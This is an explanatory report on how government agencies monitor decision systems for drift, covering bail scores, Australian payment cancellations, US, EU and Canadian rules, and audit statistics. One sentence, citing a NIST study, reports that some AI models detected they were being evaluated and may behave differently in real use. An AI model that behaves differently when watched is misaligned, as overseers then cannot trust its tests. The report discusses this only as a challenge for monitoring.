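# Monitoring and updating AI systems that make government decisions

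## What government decision systems do and how they drift

Government agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, such as who receives a benefit, whose tax return is audited and whether an arrested person is released before trial. Much of this software applies fixed rules, and a growing share uses artificial intelligence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a government inventory in which United States federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and marked 445 as "high-impact".

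An agency normally tests a system before launch, and someone with authority approves it. The approval is based on the claimants, data, law, software and staff at the time, all of which can change. Drift is a change after launch that makes a system's decisions less accurate, fair or lawful than the ones the agency approved. Monitoring means noticing drift, and updating means correcting it, ideally without causing new errors.

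### The chain from data to appeal

When someone claims housing support, for example, the agency's software joins the claim form to records the agency already holds, such as earnings reported by employers. A model or a set of rules turns these data into a score, such as an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the claim contains an error. Claims that score below a threshold go straight to payment, and those above it go to an official, who reads the file and decides whether to change or stop the payment. The agency then sends the claimant a notice, which should give reasons and explain how to appeal. An appeal body may reverse the decision.

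The term "decision system" covers this whole chain. An accurate score does not help a claimant who misses the appeal deadline because her notice was unclear. Setting the threshold is also more a policy choice than a statistical one, since no model can determine how many people with correct claims should be reviewed for the agency to catch one more error.

Four kinds of software can come at the start of the chain, and they drift in different ways. In a fixed-rule system, programmers write the law as a list of conditions. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised unemployed people who miss required tasks such as appointments, works largely like this. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at the last penalty stage recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a failure, and the software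 then cancelled the payment automatically. A fixed-rule system gives the same output for the same input until someone edits it.

A trained risk score takes its weights from past cases. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) describes a bail score whose developers examined 177 variables for 2,000 defendants from ten counties and kept 12 of them. A defendant without a phone gets 5 points, for example, and the total, which runs from 0 to 82, determines which of four risk categories the defendant falls into. An officer could calculate the score on paper. Other trained scores, such as a model that the British government has tested for benefit reviews, need a computer, but in both cases the weights stay as the developers set them.

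Some systems keep learning after launch by recalculating their weights at intervals from the latest finished cases. The system that scores a claim in June can therefore differ from the one an official approved in January, even though nobody edited it. This retraining lets the system adapt to a changing population, but it can also make the system reproduce mistakes in the agency's records.

Language models, which produce text after training on very large amounts of it, are the newest kind of decision system. An agency can have one summarise a claimant's file for the official or draft the notice. It can also let the model act on its own, such as by requesting a missing payslip and marking the claim as ready for payment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that the output of AI systems typically varies even when the input stays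 the same, which is awkward for an office that must treat equal cases equally. The agency often rents the model from a supplier, who can replace it. Real systems combine several kinds of tool. For example, a rule screens out ineligible claims, a score ranks the rest and a language model summarises the highest-ranked files.

### The example office

This section illustrates drift with an invented benefits agency, the example office. It handles 100,000 claims a year, and 5,000 of them contain a material error, meaning one that changes the payment. The office uses a trained risk score to flag 10,000 claims for review, and 3,000 of those contain material errors.

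At launch, the score flags 10,000 claims, and 3,000 of them (30%) have errors. The other 7,000 are correct, so 7,000 people go through an unnecessary review. The score finds 3,000 of the 5,000 total errors (60%). The other 2,000 errors are among the 90,000 claims that the score does not flag, so about 2.2% of those claims have errors.

A flagged claim is six times as likely to contain an error as an average one (30% against 5%), so the score works much better than picking claims at random. Still, seven in ten of the people flagged have made no error. The office may easily accept that if a review means a short phone call, but it probably should not if it stops payment during the review. A real office would also have trouble counting the 2,000 missed errors, because it would find them only by checking claims that the score did not flag.

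### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians split drift into two parts. Write X for the features of a claim (the claimant's earnings pattern, household and so on) and Y for the right answer, here whether the claim contains a material error. P(X) is then the mix of claims that arrive, and P(Y|X) is the chance of an error given the features. Together they describe the whole caseload:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

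Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X).

Suppose a large employer near the example office closes and many of its former staff take casual work. Claims with irregular earnings, which the score tends to flag, rise from 10% to 15% of the caseload. Suppose the new claims also resemble the old ones on each side of the threshold, so the error rate stays at 30% among flagged claims and 2.2% among the rest. This is covariate shift. For concept drift, suppose instead that the mix of claims stays the same, but employers start sending earnings straight to the office, so people with irregular earnings make half as many errors. Meanwhile, a new question about rent confuses claimants whom the score does not flag.

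| | At launch | After covariate shift | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged claims with errors | 3,000 (30%) | 4,500 (30%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Share of all errors found | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Correct claimants reviewed | 7,000 | 10,500 | 8,500 |
| Errors among unflagged claims | 2,000 (2.2%) | about 1,890 (2.2%) | 3,500 (3.9%) |

After the covariate shift, the score is as accurate on each claim as before, and it finds a larger share of the errors. The harm is to the review office, which has staff for 10,000 reviews but now faces 15,000, so it must rush them, let a backlog grow or raise the threshold. Covariate shift can also make the score less accurate when new claims have features that were rare in the training data, because the developers had few cases from which to estimate the error rate for such claims.

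The concept drift is worse and harder to see. The office flags as many claims as before, the claims look the same, and the total number of errors is still 5,000. A manager who watched only the incoming data would not notice that both of the score's main measures had fallen by half. The office can measure P(X) every morning, but to estimate P(Y|X) it has to find out what the right answers were.

### Bail scores after a reform

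Bail is the best-known real case of the argument. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and many judges see a score that estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Developers fit these scores to data on people whom courts released in earlier years. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) argued that bail reform undermines the fit. When a county starts to send text reminders, or offers support in place of cash bail, a given defendant becomes less likely to miss court. The defendant's record, X, has not changed, but P(Y|X) has fallen. A score fitted before the reform still gives the old estimate. Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions" and worried that judges would jail people over a risk that the reform had already reduced. Those cases would not expose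 the mistake, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

The mechanism is convincing, but figures from Colorado point in the opposite direction and suggest that the state's bail score, which dates from 2012, understated risk. Terranova and Ward checked the score on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016. They found that 30% of defendants had missed a court date and 29% had a new arrest, compared with averages of 18% and 22% in the sample behind the original score.

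This comparison was not a clean test of a reform, however. Only five of the seven counties in the later sample had been among the original ten, and the two studies may have counted outcomes differently. A county that releases more people will also release some it would once have held, which changes the mix of cases. The Colorado figures therefore refute Koepke and Robinson only if their claim is taken to be that old scores always overstate risk. But the figures are a reason to check the direction of the error rather than assume it.

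In the same study, Terranova and Ward reported an AUC of .58 for the Colorado score and counted it as validated. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that, given one defendant who failed and one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the one who failed; .50 is no better than chance. It measures only how well the tool ranks defendants. If a reform halved every defendant's chance of missing court, the order of the scores would stay the same and the AUC would hardly move, but every percentage shown to the judge would be twice the true one. An agency that revalidates a score by its AUC can therefore miss the drift that Koepke and Robinson described. Terranova and Ward then built a revised tool, which had an AUC of .65 among 3,757 released defendants in a pilot.

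P(Y|X) can also differ between groups at a single moment. In *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), Policy Research Associates found that the relation between scores for missed court dates and actual missed dates differed between white and Native American defendants, and between men and women. It recommended that the county limit its use of that scale. This matters for drift because the score has no item for race. If the racial mix of people arrested changes, the relation between score and outcome changes for the whole caseload, even if nobody in either group behaves differently. An analyst would see concept drift caused by a covariate shift in something the score leaves out.

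### Changes that the two definitions miss

P(X) describes the claims, and P(Y|X) describes the right answers to them. Neither includes the law that determines which answers are right, the supplier who runs the model, or the staff who use it.

In April 2022 Australia's parliament changed "must" to "may" in the provision behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. Until then, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the person's payment. After the change, the official also had to consider whether that was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The software had no step for this and kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure. 964 people lost payments this way before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had not intended to change its practice,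 because it thought the amendment reflected what officials already did. Its policy staff had assumed that the lawyers knew about the automation, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment.

This could be classed as concept drift, because the right answer to the same facts had changed. Statistical tests for concept drift can miss this kind of error, because they compare a system's decisions with recorded right answers, and an agency that misreads the law records those wrongly too. The Australian agencies had changed neither their procedures nor their software. Their quality checks did not find the error, and someone had to compare the code with the statute to find it.

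Changes made by a supplier are even harder to see. Suppose the firm behind the example office's score sends a new version that also flags 10,000 claims and finds 3,000 errors, so every figure matches those at launch. If the two versions agree on only 8,000 of the flagged claims, 2,000 people face a review that they would have avoided under the old version, and no official decided that they should. Caputo argues that some updates like this amend the rule a system applies. The example fits his argument, since accuracy can stay the same while the rule changes. He proposes that American administrative law should specify which updates require a new procedure, but this is not current law.

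Staff can change the decisions without changing the software. At launch, the example office's reviewers clear all 7,000 flagged claims that are correct. Suppose that after two years, work pressure leads them to trust the flag and uphold it for one in ten of these claims. The office now makes 700 wrong decisions a year, although the score, the claims and the law have not changed. Staff may also find new uses for a score. Colorado's counties adopted their tool to inform decisions about bond. In focus groups with 41 pretrial officers and 68 other users, such as judges and lawyers, Terranova and Ward heard that courts often set release and supervision conditions together. Participants found the score useful for both. Using it for both may be sensible, but checking that the score is a good guide to release would not show that it is also a good guide to supervision.

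Finally, a system's objective, the quantity it is in effect built or trained to increase, can change. For example, an office founded to correct errors might start trying to maximize the money it recovers instead.

### Why approval and freezing are not enough

A short formula shows what an approval covers. Let d(x) be the decision that the whole chain produces for a claim with features x, and let L(d(x), y) be the cost of that decision when the right answer is y. The expected cost per claim is

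R = Σ P(x) · P(y|x) · L(d(x), y)

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. A test before launch estimates R for one set of claims, under one reading of the law, with the staff then in post. Covariate shift changes P(x) and concept drift changes P(y|x). A new statute changes which answers are right and what a wrong one costs. Tired reviewers change d(x).

Freezing the software keeps constant only the part of d(x) that the software determines. This has some value because it rules out unapproved changes, and an analyst who sees worse results knows to look elsewhere for the cause. But the fault in the Australian software was that it was in effect frozen on the point that mattered. An agency that rents a language model may not even be able to freeze the software, since the supplier controls the versions.

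Testing before launch also has limits. Rao and colleagues, who ran three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the US standards institute NIST, note that most of this testing takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently in real use. They found that methods for monitoring systems after launch are still immature, so an agency cannot simply buy a proven one.

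Frequent changes to a system can also cause harm. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte consultants who reviewed the Australian system in 2025 found that side effects of repeated software changes had caused some of the harm to job seekers.

American bail systems usually address drift through periodic checks. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* cites a professional body's recommendation to revalidate bail scores every two to three years, and rechecks the New Mexico county's score on 22,387 cases from July 2017 to June 2023. Such a study can find concept drift if it examines actual failure rates as well as how the score ranks defendants by risk. However, two to three years is a long time for an error to continue. Australia's unlawful payment cancellations lasted about 27 months, and no study of predictive accuracy would have caught them, because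 the software responsible made no predictions.

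## What to set down before launch, and what the law requires afterwards

An agency can recognise drift only by comparing a system with its reference version, which is the earlier, approved version together with its recorded performance. Suppose the example office notices in its third year that it reviews one in ten disabled claimants whose claims are correct. If nobody recorded the figure at launch, the office cannot tell whether it has changed. The office can easily record it before launch, while the test results are at hand, but may be unable to reconstruct it later because staff leave and suppliers retire old versions.

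### A record for the example office

The record opens with the purpose of the system and the legal test for a right decision. The example office writes that its purpose is to pay each claimant the amount the law gives her, so both underpayments and overpayments count as errors. For the legal test, it lists each provision it applies next to the step in the chain that applies it. In Australia, a list like this would have led an official from the amended provision straight to the automatic payment cancellations.

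The record should also list each proxy, a measurable quantity that the office uses in place of the one that matters, along with its weakness. The developers wanted a score that finds claims with errors, but nobody has a complete list of those, so they trained it on claims where a past reviewer changed the payment. This works as long as reviewers change wrong payments and leave correct ones alone. The office also uses successful appeals as a proxy for wrongful decisions, which fails if an unclear notice stops people from appealing.

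The third part is performance at launch, overall and by group. The totals below come from the example office, and the split between disabled and other claimants is invented.

| | Disabled claimants | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims with errors | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims flagged | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged claims with errors | 600 (24%) | 2,400 (32%) | 3,000 (30%) |
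| Share of errors found | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct claims reviewed | 1,900 (10%) | 5,100 (6.7%) | 7,000 (7.4%) |

The score detects the same share of errors in both groups, but disabled people with correct claims are one and a half times as likely to be reviewed as others with correct claims. Someone with authority has to decide whether this difference is acceptable and sign the decision.

The office should also record how it arrived at each figure. Suppose it estimated the 2.2% error rate among unflagged claims by checking a random sample of 2,000. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.9%, so the score could be finding roughly 53% to 67% of all errors. A later result of 55% would therefore be weak evidence of drift.

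The office then sets limits, and for each one it names the person who must act.

| What the office measures | At launch | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims with errors, each month | 30% | below 26% or above 34% | Head of quality investigates within ten working days |
| Errors in a random check of 2,000 unflagged claims, twice a year | 2.2% | above 3% | Head of quality investigates and reports to the director |
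| Claims flagged, each month | about 830 | above 1,000 | Head of operations adds reviewers or asks the director for a new threshold |
| Correct claims from disabled people that go to review | 10% | above 12% | Director decides within a month whether to suspend the score |
| Stored test claims (of 5,000) whose flag changes in a new version | 0 | more than 50 | Director blocks the version until she has approved it |
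| Changes to a listed legal provision | none | any | Legal adviser compares the software with the new text before it takes effect |

The first limit has to allow for chance. With about 830 reviews a month, the share of flagged claims with errors would vary between roughly 27% and 33% even if nothing had changed. A limit of 29% would raise a false alarm about one month in four, while a limit of 26% would do so less than one month in a hundred.

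It also needs an upper limit, because a figure can improve for a bad reason. The tired reviewers in the previous section, for example, wrongly uphold the flag on 700 correct claims a year. The office would record those claims as errors, so the recorded share of errors would rise from 30% to 37%. A manager who watched only for falling performance would think the score was improving.

These limits would catch the other changes described earlier. The covariate shift produces 1,250 flags a month, the concept drift cuts the share of flagged claims with errors to 15%, and the supplier's replacement model changes the flag on about 200 of the 5,000 stored claims.

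Last, the record lists which parts staff may change without new approval. The example office lets them correct spelling on the form, add reviewers and enter the new benefit rates that parliament sets each year. Changes to the score's weights, the threshold, the data sources, the supplier's version, the instructions to reviewers and the text of the notice all need approval, as does any new use of the score. Changes to the limits also need approval, because otherwise a manager could avoid a breach by lowering the 26% limit in a month when the result is 25%.

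### How common such records are

Nobody seems to have counted how many agencies keep a record like this. The best evidence comes from the NIST study by Rao and colleagues, who started with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held online workshops with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the literature. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring:

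- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operational (whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure)
- human factors (whether people can understand the system and get good output from it)
- security (whether it resists attack and misuse)
- compliance (whether it follows the relevant laws and rules)
- large-scale impacts (whether it is good for people more widely).

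The example office's record mostly covers functionality and compliance, with a little on operations. It doesn't cover security, which would matter more if the office used a language model that claimants could manipulate through the documents they submit.

Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds as a gap under functionality. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. One participant added that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. The study did not measure how many systems lack a baseline, but these experts' remarks suggest that people who monitor AI for a living cannot assume one exists.

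### The American memorandum and its deadline

American federal agencies have to write down part of this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), classes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures agencies can carry out.

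The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees that decision. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if agencies use it in this way to decide on benefits, detect benefit fraud or inform bail decisions. But its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so a memorandum like this would not have covered Australia's payment cancellations.

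For high-impact AI, M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices:

1. The agency tests the system before launch. If it cannot see the supplier's code or model, it must find another way, such as sending queries and studying the output.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
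3. It monitors the system after launch, in a way designed to detect changes in the AI, its data or its context of use.
4. It trains and assesses the staff who operate the system.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. It gives the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It gives users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate, and takes the feedback into account.

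The second practice covers much of the example office's record, including the purpose, the metrics and the schedule. However, an agency can meet all seven practices without writing down a numerical threshold for action. Agencies now decide how often and how closely to check their systems, as Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?*. She describes the change from the Biden memorandum as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment, which slightly overstates it, because the third practice is a separate duty of ongoing monitoring.

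Agencies mostly oversee their own compliance. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who oversees the risk practices, keeps the list of AI uses and can waive a practice for a particular system. A waiver needs a written finding that the practice would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the people who can waive safeguards are also responsible for getting their agencies to use more AI.

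OMB can ask an agency to show that it has met the minimum practices. If a high-impact system does not meet them, the agency must safely stop using it. The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for an agency that keeps using such a system. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices. The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported the most progress, completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired another four or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Its new inventory has one high-impact use, a tool that removes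 personal information from documents.

Other agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft office assistants at a national laboratory. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a system just as the duties come into force should publish its reasons, and FedScoop reported none.

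The inventories showed some gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was not complete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments had posted no update: Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. Several of them make decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photos that officers take during law enforcement operations. Homeland Security had also been through more than 50 days of a partial government shutdown, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year and about similar requirements since March 2024.

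When a department's update is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is monitoring its systems. This problem is older than the memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. She expects the problem to be worst in small agencies. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., for example, was still developing its waiver policy when it published its compliance plan.

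### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own scoring system is both.

Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for monitoring the system after launch, and collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national authority, and suspend use. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, which can include a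 breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A substantial modification can require a new assessment of the system.

These rules are closer to the example office's record than the American rules are. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, and Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But the thresholds are for testing, and the deployer still has to decide what result in its own caseload should make it act.

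None of these duties binds benefits agencies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

National market surveillance authorities will check compliance and can order a provider or deployer to correct or withdraw a system. The law firm Shumaker, in *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the amendments also give the European Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for part of the enforcement. A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities,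 so a supplier could be fined heavily for a failure without the agency being fined at all.

### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has set rules for federal decision systems since 2019. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments. The directive covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment, including those that only apply fixed rules, so it applies to software that the American memorandum leaves out.

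A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose result determines which further requirements apply. The department must publish the result. According to *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), it must also review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. Before launch, it sets up tests for bias in the data and other factors that could make outcomes unfair.

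The duty that matters most for drift applies after launch. In the 2021 version of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, both to guard against unintended results and to verify that the system complied with the programme's legislation. An Australian department with the same duty to verify compliance would have had to compare its software with the amended statute at the next scheduled check. That check might not have come soon, because the department sets the schedule.

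Departments must also document the system's decisions in a way that supports this monitoring. Some systems need a peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* presents the review partly as a way to ensure departments comply with the directive. The Secretariat consulted on a fourth revision until January 2025 and planned to publish it that spring.

The directive is an instruction within government, so the department is the first to check its own compliance. Publishing the assessments lets outsiders notice if one is missing. If a department breaches the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate, within the limits of the Financial Administration Act, the law on federal financial management. That power gives no enforceable right to a claimant who received a wrong decision.

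### A standing file that courts can test

In all three systems, most of the monitoring record stays with the agency or its supplier, and the person whose claim the agency refused may never see it. To change this in American law, Caputo proposes that any agency relying on AI for rules or individual decisions keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system. The dossier would be part of the administrative record, the documents a court examines when someone challenges an agency's action.

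The file would contain much of what the example office wrote down, such as the system's role in the decision, its performance by group, the thresholds that trigger a review and the officials responsible. Caputo adds the origin of the data, the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail, a log of every change and an account of what the agency can reconstruct about a single decision. The agency would also list any information that a supplier withholds as a trade secret, and explain why. The file would be more detailed for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts mail.

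A claimant could use the file in court to argue that the agency's tests were inadequate or that it ignored a fault it knew about. If the agency had kept the file properly and obtained an independent audit, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". The claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. Audit units in the agencies would do the first checks, with the agencies' inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body) above them. A central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact.

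One objection is the expense and paperwork. Caputo himself complains about how much procedure American agencies already carry, citing a revision of a single air-quality standard that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. He answers that one audit can cover many decisions. A single audit of the example office's score would cover 100,000 claims a year, and much of the method could be reused for the next system. He accepts that if audits become more expensive in proportion to the systems' complexity, the file is one more layer of paperwork and his proposal fails.

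Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons for doubt. Participants in the NIST workshops described comprehensive monitoring as a significant cost and said qualified staff were hard to find. Savings from reuse also shrink if a supplier changes its model every few months. Matching the length of the file to the stakes would help, but someone has to decide what the stakes are. If the agency decides, relabelling a system can shorten its file, as relabelling shortened the list of duties at two agencies in April 2026.

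The other objection is that agencies would learn to fill in the file without improving the system. Caputo concedes that a court can check whether the documents exist but not whether they are accurate, so that job falls to the auditors. An agency's own auditors may miss the same problems the agency does, and he thinks the outside bodies would need more technical capacity than they have. A weak audit could then be worse than none, because it would give a poor system the benefit of the presumption. Claimants without a lawyer or a statistician would also find it hard to use their right to point out a specific flaw.

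This objection is the more serious of the two, but its strength depends on what the file has to contain. A judge can do very little with an entry that records only that monitoring is in place. She can see what went wrong without an expert if the entry records that 30% of flagged claims had errors at launch, that the lower limit was 26%, that the figure in March was 24%, and that nobody investigated.

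## How to find out whether decisions were right

Most of the limits in the example office's record depend on knowing which claims contained errors. That requires ground truth, which is the best available finding on what the right decision in a case was. Getting it takes time and money because someone has to work through the file again. Agencies lack it for most of the cases they decide.

### Why ground truth is scarce

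It often takes time to find out whether a decision was right. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this delay the "blind period". He simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions, to which he had added artificial drift. Indirect signals, such as changes in the incoming data, detected every covariate shift but never detected concept drift that left the incoming data unchanged.

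Governments can take years to find out whether their decisions were right. After a court judgment known as MM, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to change how it assessed some people with psychiatric conditions for a disability benefit. It then went back over decisions from April 2016 to September 2020. According to the parliamentary site Parallel Parliament (2026), DWP reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 arrears payments totalling £270 million. It finished in November 2025, more than nine years after the earliest decisions.

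Two trained officials can also read the same file and reach different answers, because some questions, such as whether two people live together as a couple, are matters of judgment. An agency can measure how often this happens by having two officials review the same files without seeing each other's findings. If they disagree on one file in ten, a change of staff alone could move the recorded error rate by several percentage points.

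The third difficulty, selective labels, is that an agency learns the right answer only for the cases it chose to act on. The example office can tell from its reviews that 30% of flagged claims have errors, but not that the score finds 60% of all errors, because that figure depends on the 2,000 errors in files nobody opened. The review results would be the same if there were 4,000 errors in those files.

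A benefits office is better placed to check its decisions than a bail court, which can never learn whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. The office can review any file, though it has to pay for the work and bother people whose claims are probably correct.

### What each source of evidence misses

| Source | Cases it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of flagged claims | Claims the score picks out | Errors in all other claims, and reviewers' own mistakes |
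| Appeals | Decisions that claimants contest | Overpayments, and wrong decisions that people do not notice or lack the energy to fight |
| Complaints | Cases where someone is unhappy | Most legal errors; many complaints concern delay or rudeness in a case with the right result |
| Random audit | A sample of all claims, flagged or not | Rare errors and small groups, unless the sample is large |
| Expert re-decision | Files that a specialist decides afresh | Mistakes in guidance that the specialist also follows |

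A specialist who decides a case again can repeat the original error if the official guidance is wrong. Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* reports that from April 2015 to September 2025 DWP used incorrect guidance on how to average carers' fluctuating earnings. A specialist who applied that guidance would have confirmed the wrong decisions. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a notice of a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, puts the number of carers wrongly recorded as overpaid at 26,000. DWP expects to need about two years and 200,000 file reviews to find them all. In at least some of the files, the specialist therefore has to start from the statute rather than the guidance.

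Re-decision works better when the agency checks whether its practice was lawful. DWP did this with the penalties it offers people as an alternative to prosecution for fraud. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* reports that DWP found some penalties that staff had wrongly applied, refunded them and brought in more independent senior decision makers.

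### Why few appeals prove little

Managers like to cite a low appeal rate as a sign of good decisions. But the number of successful appeals is a product of three things:

successful appeals = wrong decisions × share of those people who appeal × share of them who win

Suppose the example office makes 700 wrong decisions against claimants in a year, 20% of those people appeal, and 70% of them win. That gives 98 successful appeals. The next year the office makes 1,400 wrong decisions, but it also sends out a more confusing notice, and only 5% of the people affected appeal. If 70% of them win again, successful appeals fall to 49, so the office appears to have improved even though it made twice as many mistakes.

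Overpaid claimants have no reason to appeal, so appeals are unlikely to reveal overpayments. A 70% success rate among appeals also doesn't mean that 70% of all decisions are wrong, because claimants choose which decisions to contest and a tribunal may see evidence that the first official never had.

DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* reports that the department changed about 390 review decisions at "mandatory reconsideration", the internal check a claimant must go through before appealing. That is roughly one in 900 of the cases it reviewed. But problems with data collection left DWP unable to say how many reconsiderations it had completed, so the share of challenged decisions that were wrong is unknown. It would be about 78% if 500 people had asked for a reconsideration, but less than 1% if 50,000 had.

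Appeals are much better at revealing what kinds of errors an agency makes than how many. One appeal can expose a misreading of the law that affects thousands of people, so an agency should read every successful appeal. To learn how many errors there are, it has to review decisions that nobody has contested.

### A random audit at the example office

The office's record requires a random check of 2,000 unflagged claims twice a year. In a smaller example, the office randomly draws 1,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims, and experienced reviewers examine them as carefully as flagged ones. Since 2.2% of unflagged claims have errors, the reviewers should find about 22 claims with errors.

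Another draw might turn up 18 or 27. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies from one draw to the next. For an error rate p and a sample of n claims it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.0222 × 0.9778 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0047

or 0.47 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true rate, here between 1.3% and 3.1%. If the true rate rose to 4%, the office would expect 40 errors, which is far outside that range.

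A sample of 200 would take less work to review but would often miss the same rise. In the table, the office treats a result as a sign of change only if an unchanged error rate would produce it less than 4% of the time.

| | 200 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected at the old rate (2.2%) | 4 | 22 |
| Errors expected if the rate rises to 4% | 8 | 40 |
| Standard error at the old rate | 1.04 points | 0.47 points |
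| Errors that count as a sign of change | 9 or more | 32 or more |
| Chance of noticing the rise to 4% | 41% | 92% |

The audit also lets the office estimate the total number of errors. The office checked one in 90 unflagged claims, so each of the 22 errors it found represents 90, which gives 22 × 90 = 1,980 errors among unflagged claims. It reviewed every flagged claim, so the 3,000 errors it found there need no scaling. The estimated total is 4,980, close to the true 5,000.

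Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If y is 1 for a checked claim with an error and 0 for one without, and π is the chance the office had of checking that claim, then

estimated total = Σ y / π

summed over all the claims it checked. This works for any mixture of random and targeted checks, provided that every claim had some chance of selection and the office knows what the chance was. With 1,000 claims the estimate is still rough. The total could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,200 to 5,800, so the score could be finding between 52% and 72% of all errors.

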